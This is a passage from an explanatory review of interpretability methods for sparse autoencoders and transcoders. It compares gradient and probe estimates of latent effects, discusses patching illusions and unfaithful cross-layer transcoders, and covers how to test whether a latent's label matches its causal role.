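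Ablation (third row) makes a large edit where the latent is strongly active and none where it is inactive. If the model is also more sensitive to the latent where it is strongly active, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity underestimates the gradient effect. Steering does not have this problem because it adds the same vector to every prompt.

In the last row, the gradient estimate is twice the actual effect, while the probe happens to be right. The theorem explains why probes and gradients disagree, but it doesn't guarantee that the gradient is closer to the effect of a full-sized edit, which has to be tested experimentally.

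### Testing the predictions

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer and selected latents with FDFI. This statistical method ranks latents by how much they help predict that log-probability, accounting for dependence between latents.

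For these latents, the gradient effect of a small push was typically only 3–5% of the effect implied by the probe. Noise can make slopes fitted to small groups of prompts look too large, but in a simulation of noise alone the figure was 7–23%, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap.

The researchers then ablated one latent at a time, keeping the error term, and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change.

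| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with actual effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with actual effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe's figures look worse than guessing mostly because of how the researchers scored it. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no change when a latent fires only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. It is fairer to count only the 141 cases where the probe's slope and the gradient effect both differed significantly from zero. The two had opposite signs in 27 of these, or about 19%. Probes that averaged over all the tokens of the prompt avoided most of the zeros but still overstated the gradient effect several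 times over.

The gradient's results are more mixed than the first row suggests. On the two Gemma models, it nearly always predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but correlations of about 0.6 leave a lot of uncertainty about the size.

A latent's rank can be a poor guide to its effect, as one example shows. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 0.353, although this edit was four times as large as the next one. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so this latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations of log-probability, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd latent again had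 the larger effect, but the probability rose by only about 0.01. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient selection to beat FDFI, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

A better test of selection uses prompts that played no part in choosing the latents. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents by each method and ablated them together on new prompts. In all 28, the latents chosen by gradient had a larger effect, in either direction, than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. They also had a larger effect than FDFI's choices in 23, but that advantage was not statistically reliable once the analysis allowed for the choice of tasks. Whether a larger effect is better depends on the researcher's goal. Someone trying to correct one behaviour may prefer a latent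 that disturbs little else.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

A gradient gives the effect of a very small edit. When Guo and colleagues steered by a quarter of a standard deviation of the activation along the latent's direction, the effect matched the gradient almost perfectly. But steps of that size typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent, so the match mainly confirms that the gradients were computed correctly.

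Larger steps are a more demanding test. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers identified which FDFI-selected latent had the largest effect per unit of steering, then checked whether each method had ranked it first. Choosing at random would succeed in about 3.3 of the 28 cases on average.

| Size of the steering step | Gradient | FDFI | Probe slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
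| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Twice the maximum | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At five times the maximum activation, the gradient was hardly better than chance at finding the strongest latent, and for 65–74% of the latents its estimate was off by more than half of its own size. Researchers do use edits this large, for example when Templeton and colleagues clamped their code-error latent. For such experiments, a gradient is useful for shortlisting latents, but researchers have to run the edit at full strength to measure each one's effect.

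The same calculation can estimate side effects if the researcher names them in advance. Steering by $\varepsilon d_i$ changes any other output measure $m'$ by approximately

$$\varepsilon\, d_i \cdot \nabla m'$$

so one more backward pass would estimate, say, how much a push towards "Turkish" also raises the probability of "Arabic". Guo and colleagues measured only the probability of the correct answer, so their results don't tell us how accurate such estimates are. This approach also can't reveal a side effect that nobody thought to measure.

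### The same latent in different contexts

An average effect can also hide large differences between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The method ablates the same latent in up to 64 contexts where it is active and records how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes. Each context gives one vector of changes, and together the vectors form a cloud.

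Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction, so the immediate edit points the same way in every context. Later layers can turn it into quite different changes in the output. To measure agreement, the method takes the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the vector of logit changes in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. Suppose that removing a "France" latent lowers the logit of "France" by 2 in one context and by 5 in another, and changes nothing else. The two vectors have a similarity of 1, because only their lengths differ. Now suppose that a latent helps the model to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it lowers "apple" in one context and "car" in another, and these two vectors have a similarity of 0, although the latent does the same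 job both times.

When the vectors don't share a direction, the method checks whether they point in opposite directions along one line, form a few clusters, or stay within a subspace of a few dimensions. If it finds none of these patterns, it labels the set of vectors diffuse or assigns it no shape.

Hoang and colleagues applied this to three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They compared "value-like" latents, which are tied to fixed information, with "pointer-like" latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. The value-like latents came from RAVEL, where an algorithm had selected the latents needed to change a city's country. For the pointer-like latents, they used four tasks: copying a word that followed an earlier sequence, looking up a label, applying rules about made-up words, and translating a word after a few examples.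 They kept latents that were active at the end of the prompt in at least 90% of examples and were consistently active across different versions of each task.

The pointer-like latents do matter for these tasks. Nine of them, from the TopK SAE, were active throughout the label task. Ablating all nine cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples it had originally answered correctly. Ablating nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. In all twelve combinations of task and SAE, ablating the selected latents reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls, although the smallest drop was only 4.3 percentage points.

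Even so, very few latents of either kind had a stable effect:

| Latents | Number analysed | One shared direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

(The pointer-like total counts a latent once for each task that selected it. Another 26 value-like latents had effects along a single line in both directions or in clusters.)

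The two kinds differ mainly in the "few dimensions" column, which contains 14–36% of the value-like latents and about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" latent might make the names of other countries more likely in one sentence and shift the model towards another language in the next, so the effects would be related but not the same. A single shared direction is rare in both groups, though slightly more common among the pointer-like latents (1.3% against 0.2%), so the distinction between values and pointers does not predict which latents will act like a fixed steering vector.

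These figures probably make latents look less predictable than they are for many practical purposes, because the similarity covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and also raises or lowers each of 250,000 other logits by 0.01 at random. The random changes together form a vector of length 5, so the similarity between two contexts would be about $1/(1 + 25)$, or 0.04, even though the effect on "France" never varied. For someone who cares about one particular answer, the consistency of the effect on that answer's logit is more informative than the similarity across the whole vocabulary.

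The comparison also leaves the SAE's error term out of both runs. This isolates the latent, but later layers may respond differently to the SAE's reconstruction than to the original activations. The results come from one layer of one small model, on highly structured prompts.

The pointer-like latents are harder to steer. A researcher can't strengthen copying by always promoting the same tokens, because the right token depends on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that edits to such operations may have to adapt to the prompt and to the word the model is currently processing.

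## Can a circuit give the right output by the wrong steps?

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without using the model's steps, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways and return the same result. An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same steps as the model. Circuit faithfulness doesn't measure this, because it only compares how well the circuit and the full model do a task. A successful edit doesn't guarantee it either, since the edit may change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

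### The patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction of an activation instead of the whole vector. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

In one of their tasks, the model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model should complete it with "Mary", the name that appears only once. It can do this by tracking whether that name came first or second. Suppose that one MLP has a two-dimensional activation, which is $(1, 0)$ if the correct name came first and $(-1, 0)$ if it came second. Suppose also that later layers ignore the first coordinate and add the second to the score for whichever name came first. The second coordinate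 is zero in both cases, so this MLP contributes nothing to either answer, and other parts of the model produce the answers.

Patching from a "first" prompt into a "second" prompt along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ adds $(1, 1)$, because the two activations differ by $\sqrt2$ along this direction.

| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
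| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the whole activation has no effect, yet patching one direction within it does. The direction combines two parts. One is disconnected: it differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant: it could change the answer, but it has the same value on both prompts. The patch takes the difference from the disconnected part and writes it into the dormant one. (The earlier "sun" example worked the same way.)

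Makelov and colleagues also describe the effect as a broken cancellation. The second coordinate, $x_2$, equals half the difference between $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. On normal prompts, these two quantities rise and fall together, so their effects cancel. The patch changes only $x_1 + x_2$, so the effects no longer cancel.

They found such a direction in GPT-2 with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the model's answer when patched. The direction was in an MLP layer that an earlier circuit analysis had judged almost irrelevant to the task. In the residual stream, the same search found a direction that further experiments confirmed. They also used the idea to explain why researchers can make a model state a new fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store the old one. Such an edit may work by opening a dormant pathway.

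Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They had developed distributed alignment search, and they regard these directions as facts about a network's geometry that a good method should find. They also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, patching produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. (The original study relied on a measure of how far the logits moved, which can register a shift too small to change the answer.)

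Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is about a test for illusions, which compares a patch along the full direction with a patch along only the part that later layers read. If the second patch has much less effect, the direction fails the test. They applied it to a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is a genuine direction. The part of it that the output reads is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 5 along the full direction but only 1.8 along this part. The test therefore rejects a direction that both sides accept.

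However, the result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and after rescaling, the second patch also gives 5, contrary to the reply's claim that rescaling would widen the gap. The genuine direction then passes the test, but so does the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, because the network has only one output and the readable parts of both directions point the same way. Neither version of the test separates the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's doubts about the test but not its calculation.

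The dispute is partly about what researchers want to learn from an edit. An edit that activates a dormant pathway shows something real about what the network can do when edited, but it gives a false account of how the unedited model chose "Mary".

An SAE latent carries less of this risk than a direction that gradient descent has optimised for its effect, because SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output. But a researcher who patches thousands of latents and keeps those with the largest effects is doing a milder version of the same search. A latent's decoder direction can also be inactive on one task's prompts and active elsewhere, so its variation in ordinary text doesn't rule out the problem.

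### Compensation after ablation

A model may use a latent even if ablating it changes little. Some components are inactive until an edit weakens another component, and then they perform part of its function. McGrath and colleagues demonstrated this kind of backup in large language models in 2023.

Suppose a latent with activation $a = 4$ adds $a$ to the score for an answer, and a backup component adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - a)$.

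| | From the latent | From the backup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Latent ablated, backup free to respond | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Latent ablated, backup held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary ablation lowers the score by only 1, although the latent supplied the entire score. Attribution patching would use the slope at $a = 4$, which is 1, and predict a drop of 4. This overestimates the ablation's effect but correctly attributes all of the unedited score to the latent. So when attribution and ablation disagree, ablation isn't always the better guide to the model's normal computation.

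Researchers can expose the compensation by holding the backup at its original value, but they have to know which component to hold. Freezing everything downstream would also block the latent's ordinary indirect effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that claims that a latent is necessary or sufficient apply only to the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested.

### A transcoder that memorises

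An SAE describes an activation the model has already computed, whereas a transcoder computes a layer's output itself and can reach the right output by different steps from the model's. Olah (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he had underestimated how big this difference was. His note, which he presents as preliminary, gives a small example in which a transcoder learns something the original model does not contain.

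The model to be explained takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most coordinates are zero on any given input. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these units, one for each sign of each coordinate. Olah then repeated one input in the data, the point $p$, which has 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that fires on $p$ and writes $p$, and the latents for the three separate coordinates stopped firing on $p$.

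A simplified version with only the first three coordinates and non-negative inputs shows the drawback of this. The latent for the first coordinate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$ and writes $(1, 0, 0)$, with similar latents for the other two. The memorising latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes $(1, 1, 1)$.

| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output | Active latents |
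|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 |

A faithful transcoder needs three active latents for $(1, 1, 1)$, but this transcoder needs only one. If that input is common, the gain in sparsity outweighs the errors on rarer inputs such as $(1, 1, 0)$. Olah found that the product of how often $p$ was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity determined whether the memorising latent appeared.

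As in absorption, the general latents here stop firing on a case that a specific latent covers. But absorption in an SAE only changes how an activation is described, while this transcoder replaces three independent calculations with a lookup. A circuit built from it would make it look as if the model had memorised $p$.

### Matching the Jacobian

The error is easier to detect in the transcoder's derivatives than in its output. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. At $(1, 1, 1)$, the model's Jacobian is the identity matrix, since each output depends only on its own coordinate. In the simplified transcoder, raising any one coordinate raises all three outputs:

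$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices, which is 6 in this case. Computing full Jacobians for a large model would be too expensive, but the penalty can be estimated with random vectors $v$, since it is proportional to the average of

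$$\lVert J_{\text{model}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

With this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared from the toy transcoder, although the latents for the first three coordinates stayed slightly distorted.

A transcoder can partly avoid the sparsity penalty by using latents with large weights and strongly negative offsets. Such a latent is barely active, so it adds little to the penalty, but it still contributes a large slope. Using tanh in the penalty reduces this advantage, because a small activation is then penalized nearly as much as a large one.

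A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian has one strong component for that concept and, on Olah's rough account, nine weak ones caused by superposition. A transcoder that reproduced all ten components would copy interference that researchers want to remove. Nobody yet knows how close the match should be, and these experiments tested the penalty only on the toy problem.

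Olah also gives a reason to expect less divergence than the example might suggest. Each transcoder has to predict the original model's activations after a single step, using one layer of nonlinear units. Two sorting programs could use very different methods, but if their memory had to match after every operation, they would probably be the same program. The toy example shows that a single step still leaves some room for a different method, and a cross-layer transcoder has more room because its latents can write directly to later layers.

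### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a model whose circuit the researchers built by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer makes the comparisons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad k = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

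The second layer combines them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + k - 1)$. This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise, so the model needs two steps.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer latents, and its second-layer latents were never active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four corrected the output when a pair matched. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show the answer being computed directly from the inputs. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model recovered the second step, with latents that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $k$.

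The sparsity penalty explains the preference for shortcuts. For a cross-layer latent, the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that a latent with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, whereas two separate latents, one for each layer, have a total length of 2. The same arithmetic favours absorption, and the tanh in the usual penalty further reduces the effect of the extra length once a latent is strongly active. One proposed fix is to calculate the length separately for each layer and add the results. In this example, the penalties would then be equal, so training would no longer favour the shortcut, but it would not favour the true circuit either.

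Real language models have no known circuit to compare with, and the paper calls its evidence from them preliminary. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small in closely matched ways. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version used similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs, but they built up steadily with depth in the per-layer graphs. But the Gemma dictionaries came from different groups, so differences in training may account for part of this result.

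In one case, a per-layer graph and a cross-layer graph gave different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". In the per-layer graph, some latents promote forms of "sell", and others promote present-tense verbs in lists of present-tense verbs. The list latents fired where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists, and on none of 20 controls. Steering them down made the model write "selling", and a similar edit worked on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these latents, and it looked like pure recall of memorised text.

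The steering results show that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms, but not how much that mechanism contributes to the model's answer without steering on a text that appeared many times in its training data. The cross-layer graph could be right about this prompt, and the steps that the per-layer graph adds could matter little.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noted a possible case of skipped steps when they introduced the method. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph shows "Copenhagen" latents activating a "Denmark" latent, after which the two kinds of latent reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. They write that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the exchange happens in the original model.

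### A mechanism that researchers already knew

Another check is to trace a behaviour whose mechanism researchers have already partly worked out with other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons together lower the scores of years before the start year and raise those of later years.

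Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents on the same model. It selected the latents that contributed most on the 1711 prompt, then measured each one's effect on every possible end year for every possible start year. Many latents were recognisably related to the task and favoured larger numbers, but they differed in detail from the known neurons in two opposite ways.

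Some of the most influential latents depended very little on the start year. One promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the start, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Others were very narrow. One contributed only when the start year was between 6 and 14, and another only when it was 11. Another latent promoted even end years when the start year was odd. In ordinary text, it fired most strongly before the second half of a contrasting pair, for example on "and" in "pros and cons".

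A set of narrow latents can add up to a correct comparison, just as a multiplication table can give the same answers as working out each product. If the neurons compare years over a wide range and the transcoder looks up a rule for each small range, the transcoder is unfaithful in much the way Olah described. But ordinary feature splitting would also produce narrow latents, each correctly describing a fragment of the same calculation. The selection also used only one prompt, which favoured latents that work near 11, whereas the earlier study had combined many prompts. Goodfire measured each latent's direct contribution to the logits but ablated none, so we can't tell from its results which account better predicts the effect of an edit.

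### What the error nodes contain

An attribution graph can also go wrong by leaving out steps, since a path stops at any error node it reaches. Ameisen and colleagues call this hidden computation "dark matter" and measure it with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph can trace back to the input tokens. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37. The per-layer graph has longer paths, which give errors more places to enter, so using per-layer transcoders to avoid skipped steps can leave more of the computation unexplained.

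The score doesn't show what the errors contain. Preliminary experiments with the circuit that Marks and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause offer a clue. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model should choose a plural verb such as "go". A long chain of error nodes in the residual stream leads to latents in the later layers, including one for plural subjects in layer 18.

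When researchers mean-ablated almost all the error nodes on the last token, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, with the error nodes still ablated, raised it to about 0.8. The simplest interpretation is that the model needs information in the error nodes to compute those latents. Restoring the plural-subject latent alone was not enough, which ruled out the researchers' original guess that the whole chain served to build that one latent.

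They suggest that the model may build a concept gradually over several layers, leaving intermediate values that no single-layer SAE has learned as a latent. The errors could also contain ordinary concepts that the dictionaries missed. The restoration can't distinguish these explanations because it sets the later latents directly. It shows that later layers can finish most of the task from those latents, but not what the error nodes did to produce them.

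### Can interventions expose an unfaithful graph?

In the model with four inputs, intervening on an intermediate value reveals the shortcut. Suppose both pairs differ, so $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the answer is 1. Removing $e$ between the two layers makes the second layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$. But the cross-layer graph predicts that the answer will stay at 1, because it has no edge from the intermediate values to the answer.

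A less careful test would confirm the wrong graph. If a researcher ablates the first-layer latent and removes everything it writes to both layers, the answer drops to 0, as the graph predicts. But this edit deletes the answer directly, so the result doesn't show how the model computes it. As in the acronym example, an edit will almost always confirm a direct edge, so the effects further downstream are the real test of the graph.

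Ameisen and colleagues tested downstream predictions more broadly than in their case studies. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and measured the change in each later latent. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the actual change. This is good evidence that the graphs identify many of the important connections. But the influence score includes direct edges, some of which were bound to match the ablation results. The score also ignores signs, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes promotion from suppression.

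In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, then compared the effects on whole activations in later layers. One layer later, the two results had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size, because the replacement model cannot rescale its activations after an edit as the original does.

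Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but their responses to these edits were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Per-layer transcoders had no clear advantage over cross-layer ones. Their cosine similarities were about the same, and their squared error was lower one layer after the edit but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. If cross-layer transcoders skip steps, this did not make them obviously worse at predicting the effects of these edits, but an average over many perturbations could easily hide a missing step in one circuit.

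These results can be reconciled with the successful swap of Texas for California, because the swap edited whole groups of latents at a strength the researchers had chosen and tested only whether the answer changed as expected. An attribution graph also predicts how much changing one latent should affect each of the others at each layer. These more detailed predictions are reasonably accurate for a few layers after an edit and much less accurate in later layers.

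## How can one check that a latent's causal role matches its label?

If the label "starts with S" is correct, the latent should fire on S-words that nobody used to write the label, but not on words that merely resemble them. Editing the latent should change how the model spells a word but not its answers to other questions about that word. It makes sense to test these predictions in roughly this order, because finding out where a latent fires takes much less work than finding out what an edit changes.

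### Where the latent fires

A label that somebody wrote after reading a latent's top examples will nearly always fit those examples, so only new words can count against it. The most useful new words are near misses, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call hard negatives. They fit a rival label but not the proposed one, or the reverse:

| New word | Prediction of "starts with S" | Rival label that a correct prediction counts against |
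|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | fires | a few particular words from the top examples |
| "shoe" | fires | starts with an S sound |
| "city" | silent | starts with an S sound |
| "bus" | silent | contains an S |
| "Sarah" | fires | starts with a lower-case "s" |

Automated interpretability scores usually lack such cases. In *SAEBench*, ten of the 14 test passages for each latent are random. Random passages are easy to reject, so a label that is only roughly right can get a high score. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checking whether the label fits similar latents. For example, "starts with L" fits both the capital and the lower-case latent that Chanin and colleagues found, so it is too broad for either.

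A latent can pass a test on a handful of words and still miss many others. Most concepts have no complete list of cases, so *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses a language model to write new ones. The researchers collected 15 passages that activate a latent and cut each down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt did not include a description of the latent. In early experiments that included one, the new passages activated the latent less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

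One study tested a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages written by a language model, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor writing by the language model does not explain the misses. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with the latent's real examples. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples, versus 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

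Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This drop fits the finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption, though absorption is only one possible cause. Even among Matryoshka SAEs, larger ones were less sensitive. These averages cover only fairly common latents that need little context to fire, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled from the largest dictionary.

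Sensitivity measures a latent against its examples rather than its label. If all the examples for the S latent were names such as "Sarah", the new passages would contain names too, and the latent could get a perfect score even though the label "starts with S" was too broad. The test can also miss a rare exception. Suppose the latent fires on nine of ten S-words but not on "short". If ten new passages each use one of these words at random, the chance that none uses "short" is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. A full word list is therefore a better test of a spelling latent. Sensitivity is more useful for a concept such as "harmful request", which has no such list.

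### What the edit changes

Suppose the latent passes these tests, and ablating it on "sun" changes the activation by a vector of length 3 and lowers the score for "S" by 3. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four controls that guard against different mistakes. The null edit catches mistakes such as dropping the error term.

A push of equal length in a random direction shows how much any edit of that size disturbs the model. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt d$ with any given direction, which is about 1/48 for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. If the score is linear, the random push changes it by only about 0.06. This is a weak control, since even a latent with a similarity of 0.2 to the S direction would have nearly ten times the effect. Ablating an unrelated latent by the same amount is a stricter control, because its direction is one that real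 text produces.

Adjusting for the size of the edits can reverse a conclusion. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that ablating a latent moved the activation by a median of 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. In one comparison, rare latents in a trained dictionary seemed to have about 0.7 times the effect of equally rare ones in a random dictionary. After Noël divided each effect by the length of the edit, the ratio was about 1.7. This division does not entirely remove the influence of size, because Noël measured effects with the KL divergence, which for small edits grows with the square of the edit's length.

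Replacing a latent's value with its value on another input keeps it within its usual range, unlike clamping it to five times its maximum. For example, a latent for "starts with S" has a value of 0 on "dog", so patching that value into "sun" is the same as ablating the latent. But the model's resulting activation can still be unnatural, because no text produces the activation for "sun" with only the first-letter information missing. Later layers may therefore respond unusually.

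The remaining control is to measure answers that should not change if the label is right. If the latent represents only the first letter, then after ablating it the model should still be able to give the last letter of "sun" and the word's meaning. The "short" latent would fail this test, because ablating it removes the word's meaning along with its first letter.

### Which word to measure on

In ordinary text, a latent fires on many tokens, and researchers often ablate it on the one where it is most active. Noël pointed out that the token they measure then depends on the dictionary. Suppose two dictionaries have the same "starts with S" latent, and ablating it lowers the score by 4 on "sun" and by 1 on "said" in both. If the latent is most active on "sun" in one dictionary and on "said" in the other, a researcher will report effects of 4 and 1 and conclude that the latent's effect differs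 between the dictionaries.

To measure how often this happens, Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and six on Gemma-3-1B. Each model's six SAEs had the same initial weights, so latents with the same number started with the same direction. The SAEs differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. Noël then measured each latent's effect on the model's next-token predictions at up to six tokens. In the first run, the six SAEs produced 5,436 combinations of latent and token, of which only 49 were common to all six. In a later run on more text, two SAEs had the same top token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, though this was four times the rate expected by chance.

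Noël next measured every dictionary at the same tokens. The table gives the share of the variance that comes from particular latents having larger effects in some dictionaries than in others:

| Model | Each dictionary's own top tokens | Same tokens for all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Both columns use the same latents, so the fall comes from the choice of tokens. The 0.0% means the share was too small to detect. When Noël used a different rule to choose the shared tokens, the result for Gemma-2-2B stayed the same, but the one for Gemma-3-1B rose to 6.3%, still about half of the original disagreement. Increasing the corpus sixteenfold lowered agreement on the top token in Gemma-2-2B from 18.1% to 10.0%, because each latent had more candidate tokens.

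The comparison covers only latents that fired on a common token in all six dictionaries, about half of those tested in one model and a third in the other. The SAEs were also small, Noël trained them on 12 million tokens of text, and both models belong to the Gemma family. The disagreement about tokens also occurs in larger SAEs. Pairs of released Gemma Scope dictionaries yielded the same token for only 30–48% of the latents that Noël could match.

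Variation between tokens is a bigger concern for someone who studies one dictionary. Differences between the tokens where the same latent fired accounted for 67.4% of the variance, more than the latents, the dictionaries and their combination together. So an ablation at one token is weak evidence about a latent's usual effect. Noël reviewed five papers that ablate single latents and found that none properly reported how they chose the position, though some may have controlled for it without saying so. The recommended remedy is to measure at several tokens, use the same ones for every dictionary, and report them. First-letter experiments avoid much of the problem because the prompt fixes the word, as long as the words include some on which the latent fires weakly or not at all.

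### Changing one fact about a city

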